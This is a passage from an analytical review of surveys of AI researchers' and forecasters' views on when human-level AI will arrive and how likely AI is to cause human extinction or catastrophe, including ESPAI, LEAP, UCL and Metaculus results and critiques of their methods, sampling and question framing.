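The change is also unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the two years with Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers before comparing averages. Among respondents who stated a number of years for each probability, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The time between the surveys accounts for a little over one of those years. For FAOL the wait was 37.5 years shorter, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62 years. The other half of the respondents, who stated probabilities for given dates, seem to have moved too. They usually give later dates, yet in 2023 they forecast HLMI in 34 years, compared with the 37 years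 that Grace and colleagues report for both halves together in 2022.

The field's opinion almost certainly changed, but the survey can't show how the change was spread among individuals. Most researchers may have taken a few years off their forecasts, or a minority may have cut theirs drastically while the rest kept theirs the same. Finding out which happened would have required surveying the same researchers in both 2022 and 2023.

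Shorter-term forecasts changed much less than the forecast for HLMI, which came forward by 13 years. Both rounds asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. The dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was only 1.0 year earlier. This is partly because respondents expected most tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have come forward by 13 years. But if researchers had cut a ten-year wait by the same proportion as the wait for HLMI, the date would have come forward by about two years. The task forecasts therefore moved less even in proportion, though the proportional difference is much smaller than the difference in years.

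It is more revealing to look at which tasks moved. In the same test, seven of the 32 changed significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two, and all seven moved earlier. Five of them involve language:

- writing a bestseller (6 years sooner)
- answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5 years)
- transcribing speech
- translating speech in a new language
- answering open-ended questions with the help of the web

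Forecasts for proving publishable mathematical theorems and for automating truck driving didn't change, but the expected wait for automating the job of AI researcher fell by 22 years. Respondents seem to have just been surprised by a chatbot and concluded that the most distant milestones were much closer too. In 2019, a similar surprise about language had not changed the forecast date for HLMI.

Comparisons with 2016 seem to show timelines lengthening instead. Grace and colleagues report that by the newer rounds, the forecast dates for 15 of 18 tasks from that survey had moved later and three had moved earlier. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance had also moved, from 2025 to 2027. But the newer surveys kept tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and respondents gave future dates. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2020, the 2023 forecast could only be later, whatever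 respondents thought of AI progress. In some cases the date had presumably passed without AI doing the task, which would mean the original forecast was too early. The count of 15 out of 18 mixes these cases together, so it is weak evidence that researchers became more cautious.

Researchers also became no more likely to report that progress was speeding up. The share who thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

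### Since 2023

AI Impacts has run a 2024 round of ESPAI, with methods very similar to those of the other rounds, and its FAQ describes the results as "coming soon". In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote in a forum thread, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that they should be out soon. As of early December 2026, no full results seem to have appeared, and there is no 2024 date for HLMI to add to the table. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey of AI researchers, which made news for their views on slowing AI down rather than for any date.

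The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, with new questions about once a month, and selects them for their standing in several fields. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than half were technical or industry people, so they are a different population from the published AI researchers in ESPAI. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

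In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time, asking panelists how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The writer Nate Silver uses this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters.

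Individual forecasts moved in both directions, by more than these averages show. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A survey that drew a new sample each time would have shown only the small net rise. That rise suggests that the panel now expects more from AI by 2040, but not necessarily that its timelines have shortened. Someone could raise their answer because they think AI will matter more, without expecting any particular capability sooner.

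LEAP asked for a date for AGI in spring 2026, but there is no earlier answer to compare it with. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

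The 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists, so it is easy to misquote. As a rough guide, multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds some time in the later 2050s. That is around a decade after ESPAI's date for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The mix of experts may explain some of the gap, as may the requirement that a majority of panelists agree, which could take years after the system exists. The two figures are not a series and don't show that timelines lengthened after 2023.

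The panel's experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that company leaders and several groups of forecasters have shortened their estimates in recent years, as have AI researchers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. In February 2026 it was 2033, about seven years away, though this was two years later than the date forecast a year earlier. All these groups follow the same news, so the shift they share is weak evidence that their new estimates are right.

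### Forecasts that can already be checked

Most of these forecasts are for dates still decades away, so any errors found now are more likely to be forecasts that were too late than too early. If AI does something in 2026 that researchers expected in 2050, their forecast was too late. Nobody will know until 2050 whether a forecast for that year was too early.

Simple programming is a fairer test, because researchers expected it soon. The ESPAI item asks for "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by about 2027 in the 2022 survey, and by 2025 in the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once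 a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it tried, so the true date is probably earlier. Researchers in 2022 therefore forecast about five years for a task that was probably about a year away or less.

LEAP's panelists made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was more than four fifths of what the median expert had forecast by the end of December.

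The forecast about solving a famous mathematical problem is the hardest to score. In 2023 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Grace and colleagues don't print the year for this item, but their chart places it after HLMI, and so later than 2047, which shows how remote the achievement seemed. The two forecasts aren't quite contradictory, since machines could be better than people at mathematics and still fail at a problem that people had also failed to solve.

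On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

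This doesn't satisfy the wording of the ESPAI item, because Alpöge took part in the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which would satisfy the item if its system had worked without that kind of guidance. Even on the strictest reading, the researchers' date now looks far too late, because it would be right only if AI took another twenty years to solve such a problem without human guidance.

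A single word can matter a lot in these questions. A related ESPAI item asks when AI will "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, including coming up with the theorems. In 2023 researchers placed this shortly before HLMI. A guided proof of Riemann's 1859 conjecture is a far greater feat than most journal papers, but it doesn't meet the item's conditions, because it is neither routine nor autonomous and the AI didn't come up with the theorem.

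LEAP used an easier test in August and September 2025, asking experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann proof clearly meets that test. The median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly, and it happened within 15 months. A single event can't show that a probability was wrong, and the experts did think success more likely than not.

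## Estimates of extinction and catastrophe

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, as they can a forecast about sorting code, so the risk estimates can only be compared with one another. The best-known estimate looks very steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI team asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% each time. GovAI's respondents used the same scale in 2019 and gave a median of 2%.

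### Why the median stays at 5%

Opinion shifted between 2022 and 2023 even though the median stayed at 5%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay the same for a while and then jump. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and a few more such answers would have doubled the median. In 2023 that share fell to 38%, but the median didn't change because 58% gave at least a 5% chance.

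The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Some of the fall may be due to people dropping out of the 2022 survey before this question, which only 559 of 738 respondents answered, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 had put the risk at zero, that year's mean would have been about 10.6%. Dropouts could therefore explain at most about two thirds of the fall, and they probably explain much less.

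Means are higher than medians here because answers can't go below zero but can go far above 5%. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 29%, their median is 5% and their mean is 9%, the same as in 2023. The 29% answer accounts for nearly two thirds of that mean. The median better describes a typical respondent, but the mean makes more sense for a reader who has no idea which of the five to believe.

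This matters for any comparison with Müller and Bostrom, who published means. Their bottom category was "existential catastrophe" rather than extinction.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for AI | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
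| 100 most-cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The pooled 18% is twice ESPAI's 2023 mean, but the two technical groups gave 6% and 8%, close to the ESPAI figure. As with the dates, including the AGI conferences moves the pooled estimate away from what mainstream researchers thought. The technical groups had only 26 and 29 members, so their match with ESPAI is weak evidence of agreement.

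GovAI's 2% is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues also used medians and drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI did in 2016 and 2022. The obvious difference is that their definition of HLMI was easier to meet, so respondents were considering a less capable machine. But respondents' timelines hardly reflected that difference, so it would be surprising if their estimates of risk did. Concern may also have dipped around 2019, or a small difference between samples may look larger because respondents gave round numbers.

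### Three questions about extinction

"Extremely bad" is a loose label, and extinction is only an example of it, so Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of several more direct questions, chosen at random. All the questions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period.

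| Cause and period named in the question | Respondents, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | — | 655 | 5% | 41% |

After the 2022 round, a claim spread that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It comes from the second question, which 162 people answered. Four times as many people answered the same question in 2023, and the median was again 10%. But the claim is selective, because every other version of the question had a median of 5% in both years, and people who repeat the 10% figure rarely mention that.

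The second question's median of 10% is also logically awkward. Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower answer, but it got a higher one. Respondents were randomly assigned, so differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation. Describing a vivid mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The two sets of answers differed less than their medians did. The shares who gave at least 10% were 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, a gap that chance could produce, and the median doubled only because the second share is just over half.

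All of these figures combine the chance of extinction with the chance that people survive but lose all say over their future. Someone who expects the second outcome could answer 30% to every version of the question while giving extinction almost no chance. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between the two, but sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low, since several people wrote in about other outcomes. Headlines in January 2024 that reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity left out the second outcome.

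### Plausible, likely or most worrying

Other teams have asked about catastrophe in ways that don't produce a comparable percentage. In the NLP Metasurvey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is well below the 58% of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, even though nuclear war is a lower bar than extinction. The two results are consistent if researchers use "plausible" only for something like a 10% chance, which 38% of ESPAI's respondents gave. But the NLP Metasurvey didn't define the word, and its question excluded catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon.

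The closest thing to another estimate of extinction alone comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert said 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 10%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. The 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 5%, particularly since it has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment, but the interval is wide enough to fit many other estimates too. The superforecasters' figure is more interesting because of their track records, though nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

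A single probability also averages over very different futures. Expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* imply that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of the world's population is five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. ESPAI's respondents don't seem to have reasoned this way, or at least not strongly. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell.

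Experts in a newer study were more worried. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community, who judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. MIT Sloan, whose researchers worked on the study, describes the catastrophic risks they assessed as far above standard tolerability thresholds. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see the group's answers and may revise their own. People who study AI risk for a living presumably take it more seriously than the average conference author, and the Delphi method tends to draw answers together, so agreement within the panel is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

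In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, the result that seems to contradict ESPAI most directly. The team calls this a corrective to AI safety, which in their view dwells on speculative dangers, and concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team adds that the share was the same in universities and in industry.

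The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so they can't be compared directly. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely and a flood of AI disinformation 90% likely may well name disinformation rather than extinction. No single worry was common in the UCL data, where the most frequent, malicious use, got 10.6%. Alignment and control, which many would count as part of the concern about extinction, got another 4%.

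ESPAI contains the best evidence that both results can be true of the same people. In 2023, a random half of the sample rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. If Grace and colleagues had asked respondents for their greatest worry, few would probably have named extinction, but their median estimate of its probability would still have been 5%.

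Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still see some risk of catastrophe. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least balance the risks. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Still, the UCL result suggests that many researchers may give a figure of 5% when asked but not otherwise think about it. If they felt a 5% chance of everyone dying as keenly as a 5% chance of dying in surgery, more than 3% would surely mention it unprompted.

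Researchers' views on policy are less settled than their views on timelines or extinction risk. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In a newer survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this isn't evidence of a shift unless the two surveys' samples and questions turn out to be similar.

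### Who didn't answer

Critics of ESPAI object to both its questions and its sample. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their point about division applies better to news stories that quote only the median than to the survey itself, because the spread of individual answers is among the most prominent results that Grace and colleagues publish.

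Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from people whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He especially objected to being told to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers e-mail her requests for extra work, and suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. Others were uneasy that some of the money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

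Two of these objections can be checked. Respondents didn't have to assume HLMI to answer the direct extinction questions, and the median answers were still at least 5%. Seniority had little effect on answers, so having too many junior researchers in the sample wouldn't change the results much. Dietterich's refusal is the more serious problem, because his opinions led him to decline. If many others did the same, the respondents are more worried than the field as a whole. This is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't.

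Katja Grace addresses the concern about selection bias in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction first appeared on the third page. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, so at most 5% quit over the extinction questions. Even if the 5% who quit and another 5% who skipped the question were the least worried people in the sample, the median estimate would still be 5%.

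Her best argument is that people already committed to worrying about AI can't be producing the headline figure, because it stays the same without them. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about a tenth of all respondents called the topic a particular interest of theirs.

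This rules out the possibility that activists packed the sample, but it doesn't correct for sceptics who never replied. Even without the most engaged respondents, the sample includes only people who agreed to spend 15 minutes answering questions about the future of AI. The low dropout rate also comes from the 2023 survey, not the 2022 survey that made the 10% figure famous.

About 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't respond, and the median of 5% would be lower if enough of them were sceptics. If a tenth of them stayed away because they think the risk negligible, and the rest think like the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the median would hold. If the sceptics were a sixth of those who didn't respond, that share would fall just below half and the median would drop, but only to the next answer down, such as 3% or 4%. In 2024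 Grace gave people who declined a link to say why, and two of the twelve who used it objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but the margin is thinner than the FAQ implies.

Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher risk estimates but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which would bias the survey's risk estimates downward. Women were only 66% as likely to respond and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population.

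The UCL survey is more exposed to non-response than ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues e-mailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started. Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The published results come from 4,260, or about 4%, because the team also required a recorded "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts compares that 4% with its own 15%, which is somewhat unfair because the 15% counts everyone who answered anything. Counting only people who reached the end, ESPAI's rate is still much higher, at 14% against 5.3%. The UCL survey's figure of 3% naming existential risk could be too low or too high for the same reasons that people doubt ESPAI's 5%.

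### Percentages or odds

Respondents may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were almost a million times lower, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

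AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines ESPAI. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny number. Those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines, and so had presumably encountered other small probabilities, gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and its participants lacked researchers' training in numbers. It is still an open question which format gives more reliable answers.

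The first of these replies assumes that people have a definite probability in mind but struggle to report it. The experiment suggests that many have no such probability and construct one from cues in the question. Mentioning lightning deaths lowers the answer, and a blank box for a percentage may well raise it. AI researchers are probably less suggestible than the graduates were, but ESPAI respondents gave timelines twice as long when asked for probabilities instead of years. Giving a random subset of the next sample the "1 in X" version would show how much of the 5% depends on the format.
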